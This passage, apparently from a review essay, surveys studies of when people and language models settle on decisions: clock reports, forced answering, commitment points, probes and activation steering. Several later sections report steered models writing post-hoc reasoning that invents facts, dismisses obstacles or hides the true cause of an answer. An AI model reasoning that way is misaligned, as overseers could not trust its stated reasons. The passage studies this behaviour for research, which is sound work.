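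Kang and colleagues estimated when each decision ended by subtracting the person's fitted lag from the clock report. From subjects 1 to 4's 0.8-second trials with the three weakest motion strengths, they selected the 873 in which the estimated decision time fell within 133 ms of the midpoint of the display. In these trials, chance motion influenced the choice more in the first half of the display than in the second.

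That alone could mean that people always pay more attention to the beginning. So the researchers drew samples of the same size from trials in which the estimated decision fell further from the midpoint. The advantage of the first half was reliably smaller there (*p* < 0.007), so the clock reports could be used to identify trials in which the second half mattered less. The result held for many widths of the window around the midpoint, though for some it was only suggestive. Because the analysis compares two halves of 400 ms, it is too coarse to show how far a typical report was from the true decision time.

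### Why one person's reports failed

Subject 5's reported times did not vary with the strength of the motion in the way the model requires, and they did not predict his choices. A second experiment suggests that he nevertheless made decisions the same way as the others.

In the reaction-time experiment, the same five people answered as soon as they were ready. Only 15% of subject 5's reported decision times came before the reaction time, compared with between 52% and 98% for the other four. But the model fitted everyone's reaction times and choices, including his, and his κ was similar in the two experiments when the researchers estimated it mainly from his choices in the first. He seems to have accumulated evidence in the ordinary way and used the clock for something else.

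Kang and colleagues do not identify what this participant was timing. Based on his fitted values, his reported decision times averaged roughly 1.5 seconds after the dots appeared. On the 0.8-second trials, the beep that signaled him to answer also came at about 1.5 seconds on average. He may have been timing the beep, or the moment he got ready to respond, but nobody tested this.

Subject 5's failure makes the other four results more believable, because it shows that a normal decision-maker can fail the test. It also bears on Libet's use of skin pulses for calibration, because Subject 5 had passed the same training as everyone else and could read the clock well enough to time a beep, yet his reports of his own decision times were uninformative.

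### How much rests on the model and the sample

The results are good evidence about these five people, each of whom did hundreds of trials, but the sample is too small to tell us much about how common failures like subject 5's are. One failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The subjects were also heavily trained, and untrained people might do worse.

The central test assumes a systematic link between decision time and another behaviour, here accuracy. If the assumed link is wrong, a good prediction means much less. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* compares accumulation, in which people add up evidence, with two strategies in which they do not. In one of these, extrema detection, a person waits for a single sample of evidence strong enough to decide on. *Temporal integration is a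 robust feature of perceptual decisions* compares similar models on data from monkeys, humans and rats, and finds that accumulation explains the data better in all three species. This supports the formulas Kang and colleagues used, but does not show that these five people followed them.

The comparison of early and late motion depends less on the assumption that people accumulate evidence. Early motion would also matter more if people waited for one strong sample, because they would ignore everything after it. But the researchers still needed their fitted model to work out each person's lag.

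Kang and colleagues are inclined to think that clock reports are also valid in Libet's task, to the extent that an urge to move is a decision to move. Their data cannot settle this, because a person who flexes a finger at will has no right or wrong answer to give, so there is no accuracy to predict from the reported times. With a language model, forced answering removes the need to link reported times to accuracy.

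### Estimating one's own reaction time

When people respond as soon as they can, researchers can measure the reaction time directly and compare it with the person's own estimate. This comparison doesn't require a model of the decision, although reaction time also includes the time taken to perceive the stimulus and move a finger. In *Limits on Introspection* (Corallo, Sackur and colleagues, 2008), after each trial, people estimated how long they had taken to respond. When they did one task at a time, their estimates closely followed their reaction times.

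Participants were much worse at estimating their response times when two tasks overlapped. In a typical experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and presses a button with the left hand, then sees a plus or minus sign and presses a button with the right. If the sign appears soon after the tone, the second response is slower, often by several hundred milliseconds. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two things at once but can only choose one response at a time, so the second choice has to wait. Corallo and colleagues found that this delay did not appear at all in their 13 participants' estimates.

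Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, asked ten people for four time estimates after each trial, including their reaction times to two stimuli and the gap between the stimuli. The participants' estimates of decision time correlated highly with objective measures, but they were largely unaware of the delay before they processed the second stimulus. Marti and colleagues concluded that people do not become conscious of the second stimulus until they have dealt with the first. They would then start timing the second response too late and miss the delay.

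Bryce and Bratzke (2014), in *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, proposed a simpler explanation: people may judge how long they took by how hard the task felt. Waiting delays the second response but doesn't make the plus or minus sign harder to identify, so the estimate stays the same. If so, people's estimates on a single task can follow their reaction times even if they haven't timed anything, because harder tasks usually take longer.

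The problem could also lie in the reporting method, since people had to turn four events into two durations and mark these on a scale. Bryce and Bratzke (2017), in *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, checked this by replaying one group's trials to a second group, whose only task was to judge the times. The second group received the same tones and signs, with a vibration in each hand in place of the original person's button presses. They also did badly on the usual scale, reporting that the second interval got longer as the gap between the stimuli grew, when it had got shorter.

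The researchers then replaced the scale with a timeline, on which people placed a marker for each of the four events. The second response actually slowed by 402 ms. People who watched the replays reported a slowing of 260 ms and correctly confined it to the second response. People who had done the tasks themselves showed no sign of knowing that the second response had slowed more than the first. The people watching replays served as the outside observer control and, unusually, gave better reports than the people whose reaction times they were judging.

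Bryce and Bratzke also describe an experiment in which people compared their second reaction time with an interval presented afterwards and said which was longer. Their estimates moved towards the middle of whatever range of comparison intervals the experimenters had chosen, almost regardless of how long they had really taken. People who only watched the same trials showed much less of this shift. Doing two tasks at once apparently left people with such a poor record of their own timing that they relied on the comparison intervals instead. A researcher who had used only one range could have mistaken these answers for real estimates.

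Later work suggests the failure is less general than it first seemed. *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot* (Bryce and Bratzke, 2021) reports six experiments in which people missed the slowing when the tone came first and the visual stimulus second, as in the earlier studies, but noticed it when the visual stimulus came first. The second choice had to wait in both cases, so the wait alone cannot explain why people missed the slowing. Bryce and Bratzke think the difference lies in how memory stores sounds and sights.

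People can also judge the total length of a trial fairly well but misjudge its parts. Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, asked 16 people to estimate the time from the first stimulus to the last response. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.70 with the true times, compared with 0.24 for estimates of the second reaction time. Practice at judging the total also distorted people's later estimates of their reaction times, which were longer when the stimuli were further apart, though their second responses were actually faster then. So a person's accuracy about how long a whole task took doesn't show whether they know when they made a particular decision during it.

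## Cutting a model's reasoning short to find when its answer settles

Kang and colleagues got only one answer from each person per trial, so they needed a mathematical model to work out when the person had decided. With a language model, a researcher can cut the same reasoning off after each sentence and make the model answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with three open-weight models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. In most reasoning traces, they found a single sentence at which the model went from unsure to confident of its final answer, often with about half of the trace still to come.

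### The procedure

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They worked on competition mathematics (the MATH-500 and AIME 2025 problem sets), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

Each model first reasoned and answered in full. The researchers then split the reasoning trace into *n* sentences and built *n* + 1 prompts, each containing the question and an opening portion of the trace, from no sentences to all *n*. Each prompt closed the reasoning and, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, added "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completed each prompt with its most likely answer, and a program checked whether this was equivalent to the answer from the full trace, counting 3/2 and 1.5 as the same. The researchers used the model's own final answer for comparison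 because they wanted to find when the answer settled, whether or not it was right.

The researchers also recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after *i* sentences. The commitment point *i*\* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

*i*\* = the value of *i* from 1 to *n* for which Δᵢ is largest

Here is an invented ten-sentence trace about a question with options A to D. The final answer, B, is correct, and the text first states it in sentence 9.

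| Sentences kept | Preferred answer | Confidence in it | Change | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 0.35 | | 0.20 |
| 1 | C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | C | 0.70 | +0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | B | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 5 | B | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.50 |
| 6 | B | 0.85 | +0.35 | 0.85 |
| 7 | B | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.90 |
| 8 | B | 0.92 | +0.02 | 0.92 |
| 9 | B | 0.95 | +0.03 | 0.95 |
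| 10 | B | 0.96 | +0.01 | 0.96 |

The largest rise is 0.35, so the commitment point is sentence 6. Scalena and colleagues also sort the steps into stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it, which here is 0.35 + (0.96 − 0.35)/2 = 0.655. The model has no guess below the threshold, and above it has a final guess if its preferred answer matches the final one. Otherwise it has a mid-guess, like C after sentence 3.

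The formula doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same after the commitment point. If the model had been 90% confident of C after sentence 3, the largest rise in confidence would have been there, even though the model later dropped C. The researchers therefore checked stability separately and found that confidence stayed above the halfway threshold after the commitment point in all the traces they analysed.

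### How sharply and how early answers settle

In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, compared with only 1.4 times in the invented trace. Most confidence values were close to either the starting level or the final level.

The commitment point depended mainly on the model family. Gemma often reached its final answer after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

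The reasoning before the commitment point seems to matter. Many gpt-oss-20b traces contained at least one mid-guess that the model later abandoned. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306). When the model attempted the same problem several times, it tended to make the same mid-guesses.

After the commitment point, the models often went on checking and questioning their answers. Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after it as before. Boppana and colleagues looked at whole traces from DeepSeek-R1 on general exam questions, and found that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as common when a probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer from start to finish. Hesitation therefore suggests that the model was unsure at some stage, but a reader can't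 use it to tell whether the model is still deciding.

If the later reasoning has no effect on the answer, stopping at the commitment point should not lower accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from activations when the model had reached its final guess, and used it to stop gpt-oss-20b early on MATH-500. Stopping at the first positive reading kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five positive readings in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probe sometimes fired before the model had reached its final guess, so the lost accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning after that point was needed.

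### Corrupting the reasoning before and after the commitment point

A more direct test is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 and shifted a random share of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the commitment point and corrupted numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after that point.

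| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer unchanged, corruption before the point | Answer unchanged, corruption after the point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

With no corruption, the text up to the commitment point was enough to reproduce the final answer every time. This is good evidence that the earlier reasoning matters more, but the two corruption conditions also differed in what other text the model had. When the researchers corrupted the earlier text, they had removed everything after it, so the model had no later working that might have corrected the errors. When they corrupted the later text, the model still had the original derivation.

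Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so the model doesn't ignore that text. AIME answers are whole numbers, and models often restate their answer while checking it, so some of the corruption may have altered the stated answer itself. Either way, the result suggests that the later reasoning usually leaves the answer unchanged but can change it if it contains mistakes. This is a narrower claim than the researchers' term for the later text, "epiphenomenal", implies. They also warn that the text may have uses their test can't detect, such as helping with follow-up questions.

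### The traces left out

Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their results therefore describe problems on which reasoning made a large difference.

The study can't show how often a model has its answer before it starts reasoning, because the researchers removed the clearest cases. Including them would probably have moved the average commitment point earlier. Requiring confidence to rise by at least 0.5 also made traces with one large jump more likely to be included, so the factor of 4.6 may not hold for reasoning in general.

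A third filter removed traces in which two different answers started with the same token, because confidence depends only on the answer's first token. If the final answer is 49 but the model is about to write 420, the token "4" may still have a high probability, so the model can appear confident in 49 when it isn't. This filter removed about 9% of all traces but 51 of Gemma's 90 on AIME 2025, so Gemma's result on that benchmark rests on few traces.

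### Other definitions of the commitment point

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* requires the answer to stay the same. Its experiments use yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and Qwen3-4B has to write several lines before giving its verdict. At each token, the researchers calculate how likely the model would be to continue with each verdict:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

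The commitment point is the first token at which three conditions hold: the preferred verdict matches the one the model eventually writes, the absolute value of δ is at least 2 (about 88% confidence), and the preference doesn't flip before the verdict appears. By this rule, the model committed on average 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict was readable, in responses where the verdict appeared after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. The model also committed early in some cases where the verdict was wrong, so the measure tracks the verdict the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

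It might seem simpler to let the model continue from each cut and see what it concludes. But if the model always chooses the most likely next token, it will write the same ending from every cut. All the cuts would then give the final answer, including those made long before the preference had settled. (Continuing with some randomness avoids this problem, and researchers use it to test the importance of individual steps.)

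Two other studies use simpler rules for when an answer has settled. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest point after which the preferred action never changes, however small its lead. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples five forced answers at each cut and uses the first cut at which at least four match the final answer, whether or not later cuts agree.

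These rules give different results for the invented trace, treating the probability of B as the share of sampled answers and applying the log-odds rule to B against all other options:

| Rule | Source | Commitment point |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer never changes again | Okcu and colleagues | 4 |
| Largest rise in confidence | Scalena and colleagues | 6 |
| At least 80% of forced answers match the final one | Shen and colleagues | 6 |
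| Log-odds of at least 2, and no later change | *When Does a Language Model Commit?* | 7 |

If the model said it had decided at sentence 7, it would be right by the last rule and three sentences late by the first. A model's reports could therefore appear consistently late because of the rule the researcher chose. The text doesn't state the answer until sentence 9, so a model that relied on the text might report sentence 9.

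### Choosing a move in a maze

Okcu and colleagues applied forced answering to actions. They put gpt-oss-20b in a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned before each move, and the researchers cut this reasoning short at many points, each time making the model choose left, right, up or down. They analysed 1,276 moves.

The preferred move settled about halfway through the reasoning in the median case. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text committed to a move. The forced choice settled first in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens, so a reader who used the text's commitment to date the decision would usually place it far too late. The model wasn't just repeating a move it had already proposed, because the probability of the eventual move rose in much the same way in the reasoning before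 the first such proposal.

Okcu and colleagues describe the settling as gradual, with the preferred move changing six times on average before it became stable. Scalena and colleagues found a single sharp jump in the same model, but the two studies measured different things. The invented trace shows both patterns. It has one jump larger than the rest and also three changes of preferred answer, because B and C trade places before the jump. Averaging can also make sharp jumps look gradual if they occur at different places in different traces. Some of the difference may be real, since choosing a move is a different task from solving a mathematics problem, and the maze study did not select decisions for a large rise in confidence.

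The maze experiments also show that added text can change a settled answer. The researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. Even when the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, this changed the forced choice in 62.5% of cases. An answer is therefore settled only in the sense that the rest of the model's own reasoning doesn't change it.

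### Comparing the measured point with the written answer

In the experiment by Boppana and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the outside reader that lagged behind forced answering on recall questions. The option to respond that the text did not yet indicate an answer discouraged it from solving the question itself.

The researchers measured the gap by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy improved over the trace. A difference near zero means forced answers and the reader's predictions improved at about the same rate. A large difference means the model could give its answer before the reader could predict it.

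| Questions | DeepSeek-R1, forced answering against reader | GPT-OSS 120B, forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, mostly recall | 0.505 | 0.334 |
| GPQA-Diamond, harder science | 0.010 | 0.185 |

These figures measure rates of improvement, not how early the model settled on an answer. Two methods can improve at the same rate while one stays ahead throughout, so the 0.010 figure doesn't mean that the text revealed DeepSeek-R1's answer as soon as the model had one.

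Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made the comparison at every step, across nine models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens instead of forcing answers. This method applies the model's final output calculation to activations from earlier layers to get word probabilities. They counted the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having arrived once it contained the correct answer. On average, the two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps.

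Suppose the logit lens gave the probabilities of B in the invented trace. The signal would be on after sentence 2 and after every sentence from 4 onwards, while the text would count as having arrived only at sentences 9 and 10. The two would agree at sentences 1, 3, 9 and 10, or 40% of the time. Sentences 1 and 3 count as agreement because both signals are off, although the answer has not settled.

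Agreement ranged from 91.6% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on a set of knowledge questions to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common type, 58.0% of mismatches, was a step where the internal signal barely moved while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this type made almost no difference to accuracy, which supports the idea that much of what a model writes after its answer settles isn't needed to produce that answer.

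The 61.9% depends heavily on the proxy. The signal follows the *correct* answer, so the measure can completely miss a model settling on a wrong one. A trace can also mention the correct answer while only considering it, which would make the text appear to commit too early. The threshold of 0.3 is low, though the results were similar for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A second way of reading the activations agreed with the logit lens on about 75% of steps, and a third on more than 99%. These checks suggest that the signal is real, but they don't show that it marks when the model's own answer became fixed.

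### Whether difficulty or model family matters more

Boppana and colleagues concluded that how much a model keeps reasoning after it has its answer depends on the difficulty of the question. They also found that the final answer was readable earlier in larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller ones on the same questions, as one would expect if the questions were easier for the larger versions. Scalena and colleagues argue that model family matters more, because Gemma settled early and gpt-oss-20b settled late across different kinds of benchmarks.

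Much of this disagreement could come from the choice of traces. The first study found the largest gap on easy recall questions, which models can often answer without reasoning, and Scalena and colleagues dropped such cases. The remaining questions would differ less in difficulty, so differences between models would stand out more.

The other data show signs of both effects. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B behaved quite differently on the harder science questions (0.010 against 0.185). Difficulty alone would explain this only if the questions were much easier for GPT-OSS. Li and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks and no detectable overall difference between their four main models, though they used another measure and different models. A study that varied question difficulty for each model, and kept the questions the model could answer at once, would give better evidence than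 any of these.

### Early commitment as a sign that a model used a supplied answer

An unusually early commitment point may mean that the answer came from somewhere other than the reasoning. Shen and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 50 school mathematics problems, giving it each problem once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers at each cut.

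The model reached four matching answers out of five after a median of 72.7% of the trace without the hint and 3.2% with it. When one trace of each kind is picked at random, the model reaches that point later in the one without the hint about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. The separation was even clearer on the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, so the method wasn't just detecting wrong answers.

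This bears on basis reports as well as timing reports. If a model reports that its answer came from a calculation near the end, but forced answering gives the same answer from the start, the report is doubtful. However, the test can't show that the hint caused the early commitment. Easy problems sometimes produced early commitment without any hint. The hint also remained in the prompt at every cut, so the model could copy it when forced to answer, even if it would otherwise have worked the problem out. Early commitment is a reason to investigate a trace further, for instance by removing the hint.

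### An available answer may not be a decision

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, write that their forced-answer measurements show "which answer is available, not when the model decided". A model forced to answer may give its best guess or work out an answer on the spot, without having already settled on one. Matsuhashi and Hallett's tone experiments with people raised a similar worry, that asking about an intention might help create one. Scalena and colleagues also accept that their added phrase pushes the model towards an answer when it might have kept deliberating.

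Forced answers reflect the content of the reasoning. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut traces from five models at every tenth of their length. Giving the models the full reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over giving them none. Random tokens of the same length left accuracy close to the no-reasoning level, and reasoning from a different question helped little or lowered accuracy.

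But the way a model is made to answer can distort the result. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became much less accurate between 90% and 100% of its reasoning. In 27% of its traces, the model had already written the typesetting command for boxing a final answer, which biased its forced answer towards option A. If an answer counts as settled only once it stops changing, such a trace could appear to settle only at the very end, even though formatting caused the change.

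Arithmetic gives the clearest case of an answer that is available early but settles late. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave addition problems to successive training versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. In one experiment with 100 problems, two versions answered 99% and 98% correctly with no reasoning at all. When Dalton supplied two-thirds of a written solution and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%. With the complete solution, it recovered to between 89% and 96%.

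A half-finished solution contains partial results, such as the sum of one column, and these may lead the model to give the wrong number if it has to answer immediately. Its activations might still contain what it needs to produce the right one, so Dalton doesn't conclude that the model forgot the answer and then found it again.

In another experiment, Dalton counted a model as committed once its forced answer was correct and stayed correct at every later point measured. Halfway through the solutions, at most 18.8% of traces were committed in any combination of model versions. After 80% of the reasoning, the maximum was 44.4%. A researcher who used the first correct forced answer instead would often conclude that the model had decided before it wrote anything, whereas requiring a stable answer would put the decision near the end. Scalena and colleagues would have excluded problems that the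 model could solve without reasoning, so the sharp jumps they found are not evidence about these cases.

Some evidence suggests that the early answer was open to change. For ten problems, both versions could answer correctly immediately, but the earlier version had written a complete solution that ended in a wrong answer. When Dalton gave both versions these solutions, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the later version seven times. Having the right answer available at the start did not determine the final answer, which favours rules that require stability over rules that look for the first match. The stable point can still be too late if some of the changes before it occur only because the researcher interrupted the model halfway through a calculation.

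## Reading and changing a model's decision before it reasons

Forced answering interrupts a model to find out what it would answer, and the interruption can affect the result. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's activations as it works. Esakkiraja and colleagues read them after the model had processed a request but before it had written any reasoning, and could usually predict from them whether the model would call a tool. It is harder to establish whether the model had already decided by then.

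### Predicting a tool call

A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model can use by writing a command in a set format. Each request in the study came with descriptions of the available tools. The model reasoned, then either wrote a command or replied in ordinary text.

The main experiments used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, the model should call a tool in about 57% of cases. In the rest, it should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The researchers built the second from parts of an existing benchmark, BFCL, combining simple tasks that a tool can solve with requests that none of the available tools fit.

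Each probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the model will call a tool. The researchers trained separate probes for different layers and for nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it. They labelled each example by what the model did, whether or not it was the right action.

They measured the probes' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. AUROC fell at a point about 5% of the way through the reasoning trace, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end.

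Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. Alternatively, the model's leaning could stay the same while the probe becomes less accurate. The last token before the reasoning is part of a fixed format, whereas the token 5% of the way through could be almost any word, and that variation may make the leaning harder to detect from a single token.

The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the late probe almost always predicted the final action correctly. When the two disagreed, in less than a fifth of cases, either the early probe was wrong or the model changed its decision.

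### Pushing the model towards the other choice

To find out whether the early signal affects the action, the researchers turned it into a steering direction. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning over all the cases in which the model called a tool (μ₊), did the same for the cases in which it didn't (μ₋), and took the difference:

**v** = μ₊ − μ₋

While the model processed a new request, they changed its activations **h** at one layer:

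**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

If activations were only two numbers long, with averages of (3, 1) for calls and (1, 2) for no calls, **v** would be (2, −1). A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM on BFCL, where the activations were much larger and they used 10, 20 and 30. Even a strength of 4 adds four times the gap between the two groups' averages.

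They tested 100 held-out requests for each direction, model and benchmark. These are the shares that flipped at the highest strength:

| Model | Benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the lowest rate at full strength in the detailed results is 11%. Stronger steering usually flipped more decisions. The exception was GLM on When2Call, where steering prevented about 10% of calls at every strength.

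To test whether pushes this large flip decisions just by disrupting the model, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped no decisions. So the flips depend on the particular direction, and disruption alone rarely changes the model's action.

Steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decisions more easily when the model reasoned first. With reasoning off, the highest steering strength flipped between 18% and 29% of its decisions. Longer traces may give steering more tokens to act on, and any reasoning that steering changes becomes part of the model's input for later tokens.

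### How the reasoning defends the new choice

In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the playback volume. The early probe gave a 16% probability of a tool call. Without steering, the model reasoned that changing the volume doesn't play music and told the user that it couldn't play the song.

When steered towards a call, the model began in much the same way. It noted that the tool adjusts the volume and that the request was about playing music. Then it suggested that the user might want the song played through the volume tool, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and issued that command. The model stated the fact that rules the tool out, then argued for using it anyway. It never mentioned the actual cause, which was a list of numbers added to its activations.

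Steering in the other direction produced a different kind of argument. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one immediately. The steered model considered whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, reasoned for almost three times as long, and then asked the user for more information.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and chose one of six labels for how it had changed. Adding up the flips on which both judges agreed, across both models and benchmarks, gives these totals:

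| What the steered response did | Pushed into a call | Pushed out of a call |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, settings or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Hedged and re-examined far more | 0 | 29 |
| Argued fluently with no visible conflict | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

The task probably explains part of the difference between the columns. If no tool fits the request, a model can hardly justify a call without inventing something or ignoring a problem, but a little doubt is enough to justify not calling. The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction. They disagreed on 7% to 38% of pairs, and on BFCL they often disagreed about whether a response had invented support or dismissed an obstacle. The split between those two labels matters less than their total, which covers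 nearly all the flips into a call.

### Yes-or-no answers

The same pattern appears outside tool use. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which can write out their reasoning when asked but were not trained specifically to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

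Their probes, applied at the last token before the reasoning, scored at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social questions, 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logic overall. One would expect this if models often have an answer in advance when they don't need to reason, and work it out in the written reasoning when they do.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the wrong answer, and sorted the resulting traces by whether their premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them:

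- **Confabulation.** The model states something false that supports the new answer. One model, which had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, now called him a basketball player and found the sentence plausible.
- **Non-entailment.** The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, a model repeated this and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
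- **Hallucination.** At least one premise is false, and the conclusion doesn't follow either.

In a random sample of 200 of these traces, the judging model labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled the other five as sound, presumably by mistake. When it judged the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

More than half of the sample was therefore incoherent in both respects, and hallucination became relatively more common as the steering got stronger. Steering with random directions of the same size also flipped many answers, at rates approaching the 50% expected from guessing. But the probe's direction always flipped more, especially in the larger models, so general damage doesn't explain the whole effect.

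In the non-entailment cases, the written reasoning still supported the old answer, so steering cannot have changed the answer only by changing the reasoning that the model then followed. Cox and colleagues point out that their steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, and may have pushed the model directly towards writing "yes" or "no".

They repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI did train to reason. The probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason work out their answers mostly in the reasoning and depend less on any early leaning.

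### What a flip shows

A successful flip shows that the direction influences the decision, but even a high flip rate is no evidence that the decision was final before the model reasoned. Suppose a model starts with a 60% leaning towards a tool call and would normally decide by reasoning about the request. A constant push against the call could easily change the outcome, probably more easily than if the model had already decided.

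Cox and colleagues' other experiments support the same conclusion. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answer. But reasoning could still change an answer the model had reached early. When the researchers substituted similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of answers on the anachronisms task changed.

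A flip also doesn't show when the model made the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated their direction from activations before the reasoning, but kept adding it while the model reasoned and responded, so it could have taken effect at any of those tokens. A better test of an early decision would steer only the last token before the reasoning.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B at a single token. They gave it pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, and kept the pairs in which a verb such as "write" led to a tool call and one such as "discuss" led to a text reply. They averaged the difference in activations at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and added it once without rescaling it. On 200 new pairs, adding it produced a call for every request of the "discuss" type, and subtracting it prevented every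 call for the "write" type. In longer sessions from a telecoms benchmark, the same direction prevented 36.7% of calls and produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model had replied in text. A random direction of equal size prevented 1.5% of calls and produced none.

This is strong evidence of control at a known moment. But the model's reasoning was switched off, so the next thing it wrote was either the marker that opens a tool call or the start of a text reply. Because the decision and the next token were the same event, the experiment can't show whether the direction represents the decision or the token.

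A model's early leaning can also differ from its final answer even when no one steers the model. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in only 10. Jo used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to examine the activations just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in five of the six "drive" runs tested, but only 17% of the time on unrelated text.

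Jo's interpretation is that walking is the default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late on. But the oracle's answer was still walking immediately before the model recommended driving, when the model had presumably already settled on driving. The oracle may have been picking up how strongly the question suggests walking. It was also sensitive to wording. When the activations already covered a written recommendation to walk, the oracle identified that recommendation in 11 of 16 cases if the question offered "walk or drive", but in only 2 if the question was open. Six runs on one question can't settle the matter, but the answer an oracle reads can evidently differ from the one the model gives.

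### A settled answer or the next word

Han and colleagues showed with their synthetic puzzle that a probe that seems to detect a settled answer may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. Just before a model names a candidate, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, whether or not the candidate is its final answer.

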